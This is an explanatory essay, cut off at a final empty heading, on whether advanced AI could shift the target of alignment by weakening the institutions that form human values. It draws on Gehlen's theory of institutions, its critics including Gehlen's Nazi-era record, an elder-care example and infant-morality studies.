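# Do human values depend on institutions that advanced AI could dissolve?

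## The argument and its five steps

Institutions such as marriage, courts, paid work and religion are lasting patterns of roles, rules and habits that people expect each other to follow. One line of social thought, whose best-known advocate is the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976), holds that people need institutions because human instinct is too weak to guide conduct by itself. On this view, institutions keep order and also lead people who grow up within them to care about things like fidelity, fairness or a job well done.

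Gehlen did not have to consider advanced artificial intelligence, meaning here AI systems that can do most of what people now do for one another, paid or unpaid. If people no longer needed wages, neighbours, teachers or judges as they do now, some institutions might decline, and people's values might change with them. That would be a problem for AI developers, who want their systems to serve human values, because the same systems might change those values by weakening the institutions behind them.

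### Values, norms, preferences and institutions

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and would defend on reflection. A preference can be just a passing liking, or whatever someone picked from the options on offer. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want a way to tell love, responsibility and community apart from tastes, fads and addictions. They point out that a record of choices cannot show the difference. Someone who puts career before relationships leaves the same record whether the motive is ambition or pressure from others.

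A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people uphold through their expectations of each other. A person can follow a norm without valuing it, as when a mourner wears black only because people would notice any other colour. Internalisation is the process by which a person comes to want to follow a rule they first followed for outside reasons. Much of the dispute over institutions depends on how often this happens.

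The economist Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, defines institutions broadly as "systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions". His examples include language, money, law and table manners. He distinguishes an institution from the behaviour it produces, since the British monarchy still exists while the royal family is asleep. But the dispositions behind an institution can fade if people exercise them too seldom. An institution can then survive on paper after people have lost the habit of following it, though Hodgson does not count a law that everyone ignores as a rule.

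An organisation is one body acting within an institution. A newspaper, for example, is an organisation within the institution of journalism, and it can close without much harm to journalism. Hodgson, however, counts firms as institutions too, and *Prospects for institutional research* treats organisations as a special case of institutions, marked out by rules about who belongs and who is in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* mostly reserves the word "institution" for organisations and systems of organisations, and treats norms and roles as their parts. The broader sense suits the present question better, because some of the patterns at stake, such as what grown children owe their parents, have no organisation in charge of them.

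### What alignment is and why it needs a target

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) traces the worry behind it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. In a common method today, people pick the better of two answers from a system, and developers train the system to give more answers like those picked.

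Calling an AI system "aligned" is incomplete without saying what it is aligned to. Its alignment target is whatever it is meant to serve or conform to, which could be anything from literal instructions to considered values. Großmann argues that developers have to set the target before they know the outcome. Otherwise anyone can call a harmful result "unintended" afterwards, and "misalignment" becomes a catch-all name for failure.

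The research literature often leaves the target of alignment vague. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment, drawn from work published between 2016 and 2024 that cites four influential studies. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, and 53% treated values as static. The last figure is the most relevant to institutions but also the least reliable, because the annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as static or changing, little better than chance. They agreed about 86% of the time on the question about preferences. The review is therefore fairly good evidence that the field has mostly worked with preferences, but much weaker evidence of how many researchers assume that values are static.

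### The five steps

The argument runs:

1. Instinct leaves human conduct largely open.
2. Institutions fill the gap.
3. Institutions form people's values and do not merely enforce behaviour.
4. Advanced AI could weaken institutions faster than substitutes for them grow.
5. The alignment target would then move.

Each step can fail while the others stand.

Gehlen called the open creature of step 1 the "deficient being" (*Mängelwesen*). *Man as a deficient being*, an entry from DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, explains that he thought humans make up for weak instincts and unspecialised organs by reshaping their surroundings, and are therefore cultural by nature. Halák and Klouda (2018) reject the contrast he drew between animals in direct touch with their world and humans who are not. They may well be right, but the argument depends only on human instinct leaving a great deal undecided.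 It would fail at this step if inborn dispositions fixed most of what people care about, whatever their surroundings.

Even if conduct is open, something other than institutions might determine it, such as affection, imitation or a person's own reasoning. Hodgson argues that institutions create stable expectations and so make ordered action possible. This shows that institutions are useful, but not that they are necessary. An AI adviser that helped people plan their days and settle their quarrels is one conceivable alternative.

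The argument depends most on the claim that institutions form values. The economist Douglass North described institutions as constraints, the "rules of the game". On a strict reading, people bring their wants with them and rules change only the consequences of acting on them, so removing a rule changes conduct but not wants. Hodgson thinks institutions can also change the wants. A rule channels behaviour, and repeated behaviour becomes habit. People then find reasons for what they habitually do and attach feelings to it, until the custom has moral force and helps to keep the rule in place. He adds that institutions do not determine aspirations entirely or uniformly. He offers a mechanism, but the size of its effect is an empirical question.

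Hodgson's account also creates a problem for Edelman and colleagues, who propose to align both AI systems and institutions with what people value. If institutions help to form values, then values are not a fully independent standard for judging institutions. Edelman and colleagues' best reply is that one can still distinguish a change of values that people would endorse on reflection from drift under outside pressure. But Hodgson holds that reasons are often rationalisations of habit, and if so, reflection is not fully independent of institutions either.

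Step 4 is a forecast of how fast institutions will weaken compared with how fast replacements will form. Hodgson's loop gives some support to both sides. Institutions are hard to dislodge when they shape the people who sustain them, but once people stop exercising the habits, the loop can reverse, so that weaker habits and weaker institutions erode each other.

Großmann calls the final step *performative target shift*, meaning that an AI system's actions may influence the preferences and values against which people later judge it. His example, in which wide use of AI makes people more accepting of AI agency, is a conjecture. Whether the target moves also depends on what was chosen as the target. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would hold AI to a minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, judged by outside benchmarks instead of popular approval. This standard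 would not shift with public opinion, but its lawfulness requirement, the predictable and even-handed application of rules, presupposes a working legal system.

No author appears to have stated the whole argument. The first two steps come from philosophical anthropology, the third from sociology and institutional economics, and the last two from recent writing about AI. Because the argument combines separate literatures, a word can change meaning between steps. In the alignment papers, "values" often means recorded preferences, which can change without a change in what people would defend on reflection.

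A five-step argument is also weaker than it seems. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely to be true if the earlier steps are true should give the whole argument about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the argument doesn't depend equally on every step. If instinct turned out to supply much of human morality, institutions might still shape the rest, and steps 3 to 5 could still hold for that part.

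### The care of ageing parents

A woman of fifty, for example, might have a widowed father who can no longer manage alone. Every evening she cooks for him, sorts his pills and sits with him for an hour. She may do this for several reasons. She is attached to him. It is the custom among her relatives and neighbours for a daughter to do this, and they would talk if she stopped. In some countries, the law requires adult children to support parents who cannot support themselves. There is also economic need, because he cannot afford a nurse.

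The need for care is not an institution. Hodgson makes this point about population structure: the number of old people who need care, and of able-bodied adults who could give it, limits what a society can do, and this limit does not depend on any rule. But the custom that daughters rather than sons provide the care is an institution.

Her attachment to her father may be entirely natural, but it leaves open whether she or her brother should give up the evenings, whether a care home would be a betrayal, and how her father's claims rank against those of her own children. This is the openness described in step 1. Custom and law settle such questions differently in different places, which is step 2.

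Her evening visits alone do not show whether she values the duty, as step 3 requires. Suppose the neighbours moved away and the legislature repealed the law. If she kept coming, and thought less of herself when she missed a visit, she would have adopted the rule as her own. Her brother might stop within a month, even though he also came every week while people were watching.

If machines do the cooking and lifting and give out the pills, well and at almost no cost, the economic need disappears first, and a court has little left to order. Without daily care to give, the custom may fade too, though the daughter will probably keep the habits she formed under the old arrangement. Her children will not have had that practice. Another custom may develop in the meantime, perhaps a weekly dinner that everyone comes to regard as the least a decent child can do. Step 4 is true only if such replacements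 arrive too late or not at all.

Attachment might remain, and it might do better without the exhaustion. Machine care is also not a full replacement for human care. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) lists what it lacks. An AI system has no intrinsic concern for the person's welfare, so the care may end when the payments do. Its attention is not scarce, so it gives up little by attending to someone, and the attention may mean less. It cannot feel vulnerable in return. It also does not suffer empathy burn-out, which the paper lists as a possible advantage. These comparisons give the daughter a reason to keep visiting, since she gives up an hour of her time and her father knows it. But they compare attributes and are not findings about families, so we can't tell from them whether she will.

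Finally, an AI system might learn what families want for their old people by watching what families do. After a generation of machine care, it might find that few people sit with their fathers, and it would arrange care on that basis for people who by then did not object. Kazeev and Phan count reliance on family in old age as a legitimate cultural difference that good advice should take into account. A system built on that principle would respect this reliance where it still existed, but the principle would give it no reason to restore the reliance where it had disappeared.

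### A strong version and a weak one

On the strong version of the argument, values would collapse, meaning that without institutions people would no longer hold any value steadily enough to defend it. This is close to what the French sociologist Émile Durkheim called anomie, a condition in which social rules no longer limit or direct people's wants. On the weak version, people would still have values, but their content or strength would change. The daughter's children might rank candour or adventure above duty, or still believe in duty but feel it less.

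Durkheim was closer to the strong version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the sociologists who feared moral decay once strong, mutually supportive institutions failed, and quotes his view that a system of morals is "always the affair of a group". But he also advocated powerful professional associations, which are themselves institutions, so someone who shares his diagnosis can consistently reject step 4.

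The strong version would be hard to defend if people who lost an institution kept the values that went with it, and harder still if their children adopted those values. Evidence that similar values recur under very different institutions would also count against it, as would evidence that values help to sustain institutions as well as the reverse. Kazeev and Phan describe a joint equilibrium in which the two sustain each other. Distrust of strangers and favouritism towards one's own group may begin as sensible responses to corrupt institutions, but once people internalise them, they help to reproduce the corruption. In survey data that Kazeev and Phan cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty is "never justifiable", though such data cannot establish whether the attitude or the institution came first. If values do persist this strongly on their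 own, they seem unlikely to collapse suddenly, but they could still shift gradually, because values in a joint equilibrium lose one of their supports when the institution goes.

A study could count against the weak version only if it compared people who lost an institution with similar people who kept it, over a period long enough to include those who grew up after the loss. If both groups cared about the same things as strongly as before, the weak version would be wrong about that institution. Behaviour alone would not be enough evidence, because a daughter who stops cooking for her father when a machine does it may love him as much as before.

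The weak version can also be too easy to confirm. Views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have changed within decades, as Großmann notes, and advanced AI had no part in most of that change. Its defenders therefore have to say which value they expect to shift, in which direction, and by how much more than it would have changed anyway.

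## How institutions are said to replace instinct

Gehlen developed his theory over three books. *Der Mensch* (1940), published in English as *Man*, is about what kind of animal a human being is. *Urmensch und Spätkultur* (1956), roughly "Early Man and Late Culture", is about how institutions form and why they last. In *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (1957), published in English as *Man in the Age of Technology*, he asked what industrial society does to people who depend on institutions. The resulting theory is a chain of causes that starts with an animal with too little instinct and ends with a person who keeps a custom for its own sake and feels guilty about breaking it.

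### An animal without an environment of its own

The argument starts from a comparison between animals and humans that the philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder made in 1772. As Halák and Klouda retell it, Herder held that the narrower the sphere in which an animal acts, the sharper its senses and instincts are. A spider, for example, does few things but doesn't need to be taught them. Humans have no such sphere. Their senses are weak and unfocused, and they live in a "whole ocean of sensations". Herder thought that they orient themselves through language, by naming things.

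Gehlen adopted Herder's account almost unchanged. In *Ist der Anthropos der gegenwärtigen Philosophischen Anthropologie der Mensch des Abendlandes?*, Saage quotes Gehlen's verdict that anthropology had not advanced a step since Herder and did not need to, because Herder had found the truth. Gehlen added the biology of his own time, including Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in an environment made up of the few signals that matter to it. Uexküll's best-known example is the tick, which drops from its twig when it smells the butyric acid on a passing mammal. A human being in the same wood receives thousands of impressions, none of which determines what that person does next.

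Klinger (1997) explains in *Zucht und Leistung* that Gehlen's deficient being also has more drive than its immediate needs can use up. Gehlen's main example was sexual desire, since in humans it is no longer tied to the rhythms of nature. This surplus makes great undertakings possible, but it starts as undirected pressure, so people have to inhibit some drives and train others. The evidence for the surplus is thin. Gehlen inferred it from the fact that humans are unspecialised, and Saage, who defends much of Gehlen's anthropology, concedes that there are no physiological findings about it.

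Later biologists found more inborn structure in human behavior than Gehlen thought there was, but the rest of his theory needs only the weaker premise that instinct leaves much of our behavior undecided.

### From habit to relief

Gehlen described humans as deficient beings who survive by changing their surroundings. They lack natural weapons, so they make artificial ones to replace the missing organs. A hammer or a microscope strengthens an organ they do have, and a cart spares them the labour of dragging. Gehlen noted that an aircraft does all three, because it replaces the wings people lack, outdoes every natural flyer and spares the traveller any effort. He called this saving of effort relief, and he thought that habits and institutions provide it too.

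Petersen and Manstetten (2009), in *Beständigkeit im Raum des Sozialen*, reconstruct his account of how habits form. Even hunger starts as a vague sense of lack, which gives a person no reason to do anything in particular. It becomes a definite want, say for the cheese in the fridge, only when the person has in mind something they could do about it. They try a movement, feel whether it worked, correct it, and after enough repetitions do it without thinking. The habit then takes the place of the instinctive reaction an animal would have.

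Tools help because they limit how much people can act on whim. A knife cuts well only when someone holds it a certain way, so different people at different times make much the same movement and can understand one another's actions.

Relief means that people no longer have to decide everything afresh. A person's own habits provide this relief, and institutions extend it to everybody by making other people predictable. A shopkeeper and a customer who have never met both know what will happen next, so they don't have to work out whether to trust each other over payment and can attend to something else.

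Relief can also change the need itself. Gehlen used the term background fulfilment (*Hintergrundserfüllung*) for cases where people can satisfy a need so reliably that they stop feeling it. Someone with a full larder still gets hungry before dinner, but no longer worries about going hungry next month. A home does the same for the need for shelter, and a family for the need for company. If Gehlen was right, people who live with a working institution are poor judges of what it does for them, because they rarely feel the need it meets.

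An institution in Gehlen's sense is more than a habit. Petersen and Manstetten contrast regularly eating a piece of bread out of the hand at midday with having a meal at a fixed hour and a laid table. Only the meal is an institution, because it has a ceremonial side that does nothing to satisfy hunger. Gehlen thought people's loyalty depends on this ceremony, and he attributed much of the authority of judges and doctors to what they wear. His concept is therefore narrower than Hodgson's, which covers any established social rule. Petersen and Manstetten think he would have counted the traffic code only as part of the law and of road traffic, not as an institution in its own right. By this standard, AI could take over many technical rules without affecting any institution.

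### How motives come loose from purposes

Besides steadying people's conduct, institutions begin to affect what people care about when someone's reason for doing an activity separates from the activity's purpose. Gehlen called this the separation of motive from purpose. In his example, a farmer looks at his fields and says that the work has to be done. The purpose of the work is to feed people, but the farmer is not thinking of them.

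Once the original reason for an activity has receded, new motives can form. Halák and Klouda give Gehlen's example of sport. A beginner has to control every movement, but players who have mastered the moves can discover the joy of moving, rivalry, companionship and prestige. Gehlen explained the profit motive similarly. People who run a firm under competition have to seek profit for the firm to survive, and they learn the attitude from their position. He denied that people have an inborn drive to acquire, and held that the love of power also comes from posts that somebody has to fill.

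The purpose of an institution can also change. Gehlen pointed to large firms whose benefits for workers were so generous that profit, once the aim, had become only a condition of staying in business. He also mentioned unprofitable firms that governments keep alive to save jobs. Such an institution has become an end in itself. People acting within it ask what the office, the marriage or the work requires, and set aside what they will get out of it.

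People also come to feel bound by institutions. Even an exchange of letters can be a small institution, and a person who leaves a letter unanswered for too long feels guilty. Petersen and Manstetten think Gehlen's real achievement is showing how institutions give rise to guilt, shame and indignation. They add that he does not show whether any of the duties behind these feelings is justified, which would take reasons and not just an account of how the feelings arose.

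The daughter who cooks for her father every evening could pass through the same stages. She might start because he has broken his hip, continue out of habit after it heals, come to enjoy the talk over dinner, and eventually feel that she has let him down on any evening she stays home.

It is less clear that she would then hold a value, if a value is something a person would defend on reflection. Gehlen thought that habit suspends the question of what an activity is for, and that nobody can act and reflect at the same time. On this view, an institution works best where people do not examine it. Halák and Klouda find this inconsistent. If institutions give people many motives for the same conduct, people have something to weigh, yet Gehlen describes them as passively carrying out a pattern. The argument about AI and values needs this correction, because it requires that people can first acquire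 a motive through habit and later find their own reasons to keep it.

### Sexuality and marriage

Marriage is Gehlen's best-known example. He argued that human sexual desire has no short mating season and no fixed pattern of behaviour, and does not attach firmly to one object. It therefore cannot explain why two people stay together for forty years. He thought passionate love could last outside an institution only in the rarest cases.

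Marriage makes sexual satisfaction dependable, so desire loses much of its urgency. The couple also build up shared habits, such as running a household, seeing friends and bringing up children, which give them reasons to stay together even when desire is weak. Gehlen called this overdetermination, meaning that several reasons support the arrangement at once. With desire less urgent and daily life in order, subtler feelings can grow, such as attachment and mutual reliance. He believed that only the institution makes these feelings possible and stable. Desire changes too. Ideally it settles on one's own husband or wife, and sex becomes a way of expressing something about the relationship, so that a need marriage originally met now helps sustain the marriage.

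The example supports less than Gehlen wanted. Couples who live together for decades without marrying build up the same habits, so Halák and Klouda extend his analysis to any culturally shaped form of living together. Shared tasks and the expectation that the relationship will last seem to matter more than the wedding in forming these habits. Gehlen's reading of these familiar facts is plausible, but he did not test it by comparing married and unmarried couples.

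Gehlen's account suggests that if several reasons hold a couple together, losing one should do little harm. Losing many within a short time should leave the couple dependent on desire and affection, which he thought too changeable to keep them together.

### What happens when institutions weaken

Gehlen believed that modern institutions were already in decline. They had become abstract and lost much of their visible ceremony. People's lives increasingly depended on distant events that they couldn't see clearly or influence. They knew of these events from reports that already contained somebody's commentary, so they formed opinions about things they had no experience of.

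As a result, decisions return to the individual. People without customs they can trust to be right have to constantly examine their surroundings and their own conduct, and improvise decisions of principle. Petersen and Manstetten quote Gehlen's description of this as "a kind of chronic state of alarm". Conduct comes to depend on moods, feelings and opinions, which are too unstable to support it. People also take on responsibilities they cannot meet. Gehlen complained of those who felt responsible for "the West" instead of their own town or village, and for "culture" instead of their bookcase.

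Gehlen called this condition the new subjectivism, and he saw it more as an effect of weak institutions than as their cause. In his view, preaching values cannot repair the damage, because attitudes last only with outside support and new norms have to grow out of direct dealings with reality. Durkheim's anomie is a related idea, but it concerns unlimited wants, while Gehlen worried about people having to make decisions without support. The philosopher Theodor Adorno, who debated with Gehlen, doubted that sparing people such decisions was good for them.

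Gehlen measured none of this. He contrasted a ceremonious past with a present he saw as formless, and his hostility to modern individualism often distorted his analysis. The sociologist Helmut Schelsky, whose views were otherwise close to his, answered that institutions can also meet the individual's need to reflect and criticise. Parliaments and courts of appeal, for example, let people disagree according to rules. If Schelsky was right, people can have more to decide and still have institutions to support them.

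### Berger and Luckmann's general version

Many English-speaking readers met Gehlen's ideas without knowing they were his. Turner (2023), in *Peter L. Berger and Arnold Gehlen*, says Gehlen was in many ways the theoretical backbone of *Invitation to Sociology* (1963), a popular textbook by the sociologist Peter Berger, although few students would have noticed him in the footnotes. Berger and Hansfried Kellner wrote an article on Gehlen's theory in 1965. A year later, Berger and Thomas Luckmann drew on the theory for a general account of society in *The Social Construction of Reality*.

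Berger and Luckmann describe three continuous processes. In externalisation, people act on the world and create an order, because their biology does not provide one. In objectivation, they come to experience what they have made as a fact outside them, such as a language whose grammar no single speaker can change. In internalisation, people take this order back into their own minds, mostly in childhood. A child comes to want to follow rules, and also takes on a picture of what is real and of who he or she is.

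Berger and Luckmann illustrate this with two strangers, A and B, who have to live together. Each notices the other's habits and learns to expect certain actions, until both see each of them as having a role. Berger and Luckmann call this reciprocal typification and consider it the beginning of an institution. While only A and B are involved, they remember how the arrangement came about and can change it fairly easily. Their children know it only as the way things are done. Because the children did not see the reasons for it, the parents have to explain it and sometimes enforce it with punishment. In the process, the arrangement becomes more fixed for the parents too.

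Petersen and Manstetten point out that Gehlen derived institutions from habit and tool use, which one person could manage alone, and brought in social relations only afterwards. Berger and Luckmann kept his ideas of habit and relief but made mutual expectation part of the definition of an institution.

Berger also adopted the distinction between the background, which contains everything people do without asking whether to do it, and the foreground, which contains what they treat as a choice. He used "deinstitutionalisation" to mean a shift from the background into the foreground. For example, a village woman whose parents arranged her marriage within the local faith had little to decide. Her granddaughter in the city decides whether to marry, whom to marry and what to believe, and she knows people who have decided otherwise. In *The Homeless Mind* (1973), Peter Berger, Brigitte Berger and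 Kellner argued that private life had become especially short of firm institutions, while large organisations continued to regulate life at work.

An institution can survive deinstitutionalisation in this sense. The granddaughter may marry in church and mean her vows. Berger later stopped expecting modern life to make religion wither, but he still held that modern life makes faith a choice. A value can therefore survive the move into the foreground, although people then need reasons for it where custom used to be enough. This fits the weak version of the argument, in which values change but do not collapse.

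### Gehlen's National Socialist career

Klinger documents that Gehlen was a National Socialist who benefited from the regime's persecution of other scholars. Gehlen joined the party on 1 May 1933, at the age of 29. Five days later the Prussian ministry appointed him in Frankfurt to stand in for the theologian Paul Tillich, whom the regime had classed as politically unreliable. In November he signed the professors' declaration of allegiance to Hitler. In 1934 he took over the Leipzig chair of Hans Driesch, his doctoral supervisor, whom the regime had forced out.

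He led a local party cell until 1935, and for two semesters he judged the political suitability of candidates for academic posts in Leipzig. He taught courses for party functionaries and, until 1940, assessed new philosophical books for the office of Alfred Rosenberg, a leading party ideologist. In a secret 1938 report, the SS security service praised him as an effective force for the political activation of philosophy. He went on to hold chairs in Königsberg and Vienna.

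The first edition of *Man* reflects this career. In it Gehlen defined the human being as a creature of *Zucht*, a German word for discipline that he extended to cover self-control, upbringing and breeding. He left race theory to a later, more specialised science, but he also wrote of the "high performance of a particular race" and of heredity and the choice of mates. A passage on "highest leadership systems" discussed worldviews that prescribe some actions in detail and rule out others. He took from Rosenberg the aim of asserting "Germanic character values". He altered the sections on heredity and leadership for the 1950 edition, but Saage knows of no explicit correction.

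Gehlen lost his post in 1945. He later taught at the school of administration in Speyer and became professor of sociology in Aachen in the early 1960s. Late in life he said that living under four German systems of government had made him a firm defender of institutions.

Several parts of his theory do not depend on these politics. The comparison with animals comes from Herder. Berger and Luckmann used the ideas of habit and relief in a book that many readers in the 1960s took as permission to change society, since people can remake what they have made. Helmuth Plessner, another founder of philosophical anthropology, also started from human openness, and Saage cites Plessner's work as proof that this starting point need not lead to an authoritarian conclusion.

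Gehlen's politics are more relevant to his demand for unquestioned authority. He gave this authority to leadership systems in his 1940 book and to institutions in his 1956 book, but in both he treated individual judgement mainly as a source of disorder. Petersen and Manstetten, who think his theory is unjustly neglected, reject this view of the individual and his belief that people cannot criticise institutions rationally. Halák and Klouda add that his wish to defend the major traditional institutions led him to neglect softer ones, such as language, and to treat relief more as a restriction than as an opening for new motives. The argument about AI does not require unquestioned authority, only that people need some steady outside support for what they care about. They may be able to criticise and reform this support without losing it.

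### Objections to the theory as a description

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who became Gehlen's best-known critic, objected in 1958 that Gehlen had mistaken an early stage of history for human nature. In the passage that Saage quotes, Habermas says that the force of institutions in archaic societies seems to restore the link between instinct and trigger at the level of learned behaviour. He grants that this may well be true of those societies, but argues that Gehlen attributed it to all human beings. As a result, people appear to need repression forever, and an authoritarian society appears to follow from their nature.

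Gehlen's defenders can reply that many of his examples, such as the firm, the correspondence and the judge's robe, are modern. Anyone who has worked in an office has seen motives separate from purposes. Saage, answering the related charge that Gehlen described only Western people, distinguishes the origin of a theory from the range of cases in which it holds. This supports Gehlen's account of the mechanism, but not his conclusion about authority. Gehlen himself insisted that two thresholds, monotheism and industrial science, separate modern minds from archaic ones. If he was right, the unquestioning observance of archaic ritual is a poor guide to what modern people need, and Habermas has the stronger argument on this point.

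According to Halák and Klouda, the social philosophers Axel Honneth and Hans Joas objected in 1980 that Gehlen analysed language at length but underrated it as a means by which people relate to one another. The objection matters because people can steady each other's conduct by talking. For example, a brother and sister can agree who will visit their father on which days, even if they have no custom to follow.

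Gehlen did take some account of relations between people. Petersen and Manstetten show that he assumed a basic need for sociability, held that communication requires each person to take the other's role, and treated gift exchange as a way of reaching an understanding. He added that reciprocity meets this need only if people can count on it to last. Agreements do depend on institutions, since the brother's promise is worth little where nobody expects people to keep promises. But Honneth and Joas are right about the order of explanation, and Berger and Luckmann's version, which begins with two people, avoids the fault. In a 1964 essay, Berger and Kellner described marriage as a continuing conversation through which a couple build a common world. If conversation can do this, it might also make up for a lost custom, provided people still have reason to talk to each other.

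The Greek philosopher Panajotis Kondylis (1943–1998) raised a different difficulty in notes for an unfinished work on social theory. Horst (2023), in *The Concept of Institution by Kondylis and Gehlen*, uses these notes to argue that Gehlen cannot explain why institutions change or end. Kondylis traced institutions to a quest for power, by which he meant, without reproach, the pursuit of influence and standing. A good hunter who shares his kill gains prestige in a small band. When the group grows too large for one person's authority to reach everyone, impersonal rules and offices take over.

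People then compete over how to interpret the rules, and a rival interpretation can transform an institution or bring it down. According to Horst, Kondylis thought that relief adds to this danger, because the energy institutions free by meeting needs in the background goes into struggles for power. Economic changes can also weaken institutions. When people produce and live differently, the old rules no longer resolve the questions they face, and some people begin to break them. After enough breaches, those who still obey see little point in it.

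An episode from Hawaii also counts against Gehlen. Captain Cook's sailors asked Polynesians why men and women must not eat together, and were told only that it was taboo. Gehlen might have taken the lack of a reason as a sign that the institution was strong, since people had stopped questioning it. But in 1819, some forty years later, King Kamehameha II easily abolished the taboos in Hawaii. Petersen and Manstetten, who take the story from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, conclude that the lack of questioning had hidden the fact that the taboos had already lost their meaning, and that a stable institution needs a reason that people could give if pressed.

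Gehlen describes how institutions take on new purposes, and he blames their decline on the loss of ceremony and first-hand experience. He says much less about how new institutions arise once the old ones are weak, or why some fall within a year while others last for centuries. Kondylis's answer is also flawed, because he attributes both the building and the destruction of institutions to a quest for power, which can explain any outcome after the event. His claim about the economy is easier to check, since researchers can look for places where people's way of making a living changed quickly and see whether their institutions changed soon afterwards.

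## How much of human morality is innate

Critics of Gehlen's contrast between animals and humans have argued that animals are more flexible than he thought and that humans have more instincts than he allowed. The point about humans matters more here because, if people are born with much of their morality, they might keep it whatever happened to marriage, law or paid work.

### Flexible animals

Halák and Klouda draw on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961) to make the case about animals. A newly hatched gosling is ready to follow its mother but has no inborn picture of her. It follows whatever makes the right impression on it early in life, which in the best-known case was the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. Merleau-Ponty concluded that animals approach their surroundings with standards, such as what counts as a mother or as prey, and that experience fills in or changes these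 standards. He called the standards "norms" and the events that shape them "institutions", though he did not mean social rules by either term.

On this view, the kind of animal Gehlen compared humans with does not exist. But some of the examples support this better than others. Halák and Klouda also mention predatory fish, which bite at a spinning lure because it exaggerates a few signs of their prey. They take this to mean that the fish interprets its surroundings, but it could just as well be responding automatically to a simple trigger, which is how Gehlen pictured animals. The gosling is a better example, but it learns only a narrow range of things, and in a short period. A human child has to learn what to eat, whom to obey, what belongs to whom and whom she may marry. The difference may be only one of degree, but that is enough for step 1 of the argument.

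The objection is stronger against step 2. The gosling learns whom to follow from one early experience, without any custom. So even if instinct leaves something open, people may not need institutions to settle it. A child's attachment to whoever looks after her may settle part of it similarly. Halák and Klouda also reject Gehlen's view that openness is a burden. Following Merleau-Ponty, they think a more open creature can distinguish more kinds of situation and do more in each.

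### Human instincts

Fifty years before Gehlen's *Man*, the American psychologist William James argued against the idea that humans have few instincts. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he held that humans have more instincts than other animals, and he counted sympathy, rivalry, acquisitiveness, shame and parental love among them. He thought people seem to act freely because their instincts often conflict, as when curiosity draws a child towards a stranger and shyness holds her back, and because habits soon mask what began as instinct.

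This explanation supports Gehlen's view more than James's list of instincts undermines it. Someone with instincts for both sympathy and acquisition still has no instinct for how much to give away. Many conflicting instincts can leave people as unsure how to act as a few weak ones would, and they would still need some way to rank their instincts.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, revived James's view in *The Adapted Mind* (1992), a collection they edited with Jerome Barkow. They argued that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, each evolved to solve a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly. Their best-known evidence comes from a logic puzzle in which participants see four cards and say which they would have to turn over to check whether a rule is broken. When the rule is about letters and numbers, fewer than a quarter usually choose correctly.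 When the rule is a social bargain, under which anyone who takes a benefit must give something in return, roughly two thirds to four fifths choose the cards that could expose a cheat.

Cosmides and Tooby inferred that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats. Other psychologists explain the result by a general skill in reasoning about permission, or by wording that draws attention to the right cards. Even if Cosmides and Tooby are right, the mechanism can detect cheating only when a person knows the terms of the bargain. People may be born ready to notice cheats, much as goslings hatch ready to follow a mother, but have to learn from those around them what each person owes.

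### What infants prefer

If some of human morality is innate, it might be visible in infants before they have had much chance to learn it. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character then pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. When an experimenter afterwards offered the infants both characters, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

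Many people took this as evidence of an inborn moral sense, but later attempts to repeat it gave mixed results. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories, therefore ran the hill experiment on a much larger scale, with Hamlin among the researchers. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months at 37 laboratories and could use the data from 567 of them. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 49.34% preferred the helper, about what random choice would produce. In a control version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance. The paper concludes that the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

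This is much better evidence than the original results from 28 infants, at least about the hill scene and about reaching as a measure. Other methods might still detect a preference. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants looked longer at a helper in a different scene involving a ball. It suggests that this scene may produce a larger effect than the hill, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the paper also lists five failed replications and reports mixed evidence on whether infants can judge a character who behaves inconsistently.

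The most striking claim for an early preference comes from *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments on babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania. The babies saw two looping animations side by side. In one, a grey ball pushed another up a slope it had been trying to climb. In the other, the ball pushed the climber down. Over two trials of up to a minute each, 18 newborns looked at the helping scene for 45.6 seconds on average and at the hindering scene for 30.1 seconds. Another 18 saw similar scenes in which the pushed ball never moved by itself, and they showed no reliable preference overall. A simpler experiment, in which one ball either approached another or backed away from it, gave a similar result.

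Geraci and colleagues then preregistered a repeat of the helping experiment with 18 more newborns and found much the same difference (45.2 seconds against 28.2). They could not repeat the control version because the first author was changing universities and losing access to the hospital. The samples are small, and in the first helping experiment the whole difference came from the first trial. Given the ManyBabies result, relying on groups of 18 would be unwise until other laboratories have repeated the work.

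Even if the finding holds up, it only shows what newborns pay attention to. People look longer at a quarrel than at a queue, for example, but don't approve of it more. Geraci and colleagues say that the newborns may have been responding to one agent's movements aligning with another's, which would be a social preference but not yet a moral one. Humans are probably born with some interest in how others treat each other, but the infant studies don't establish that they are born thinking helpfulness is good.

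### What societies have in common

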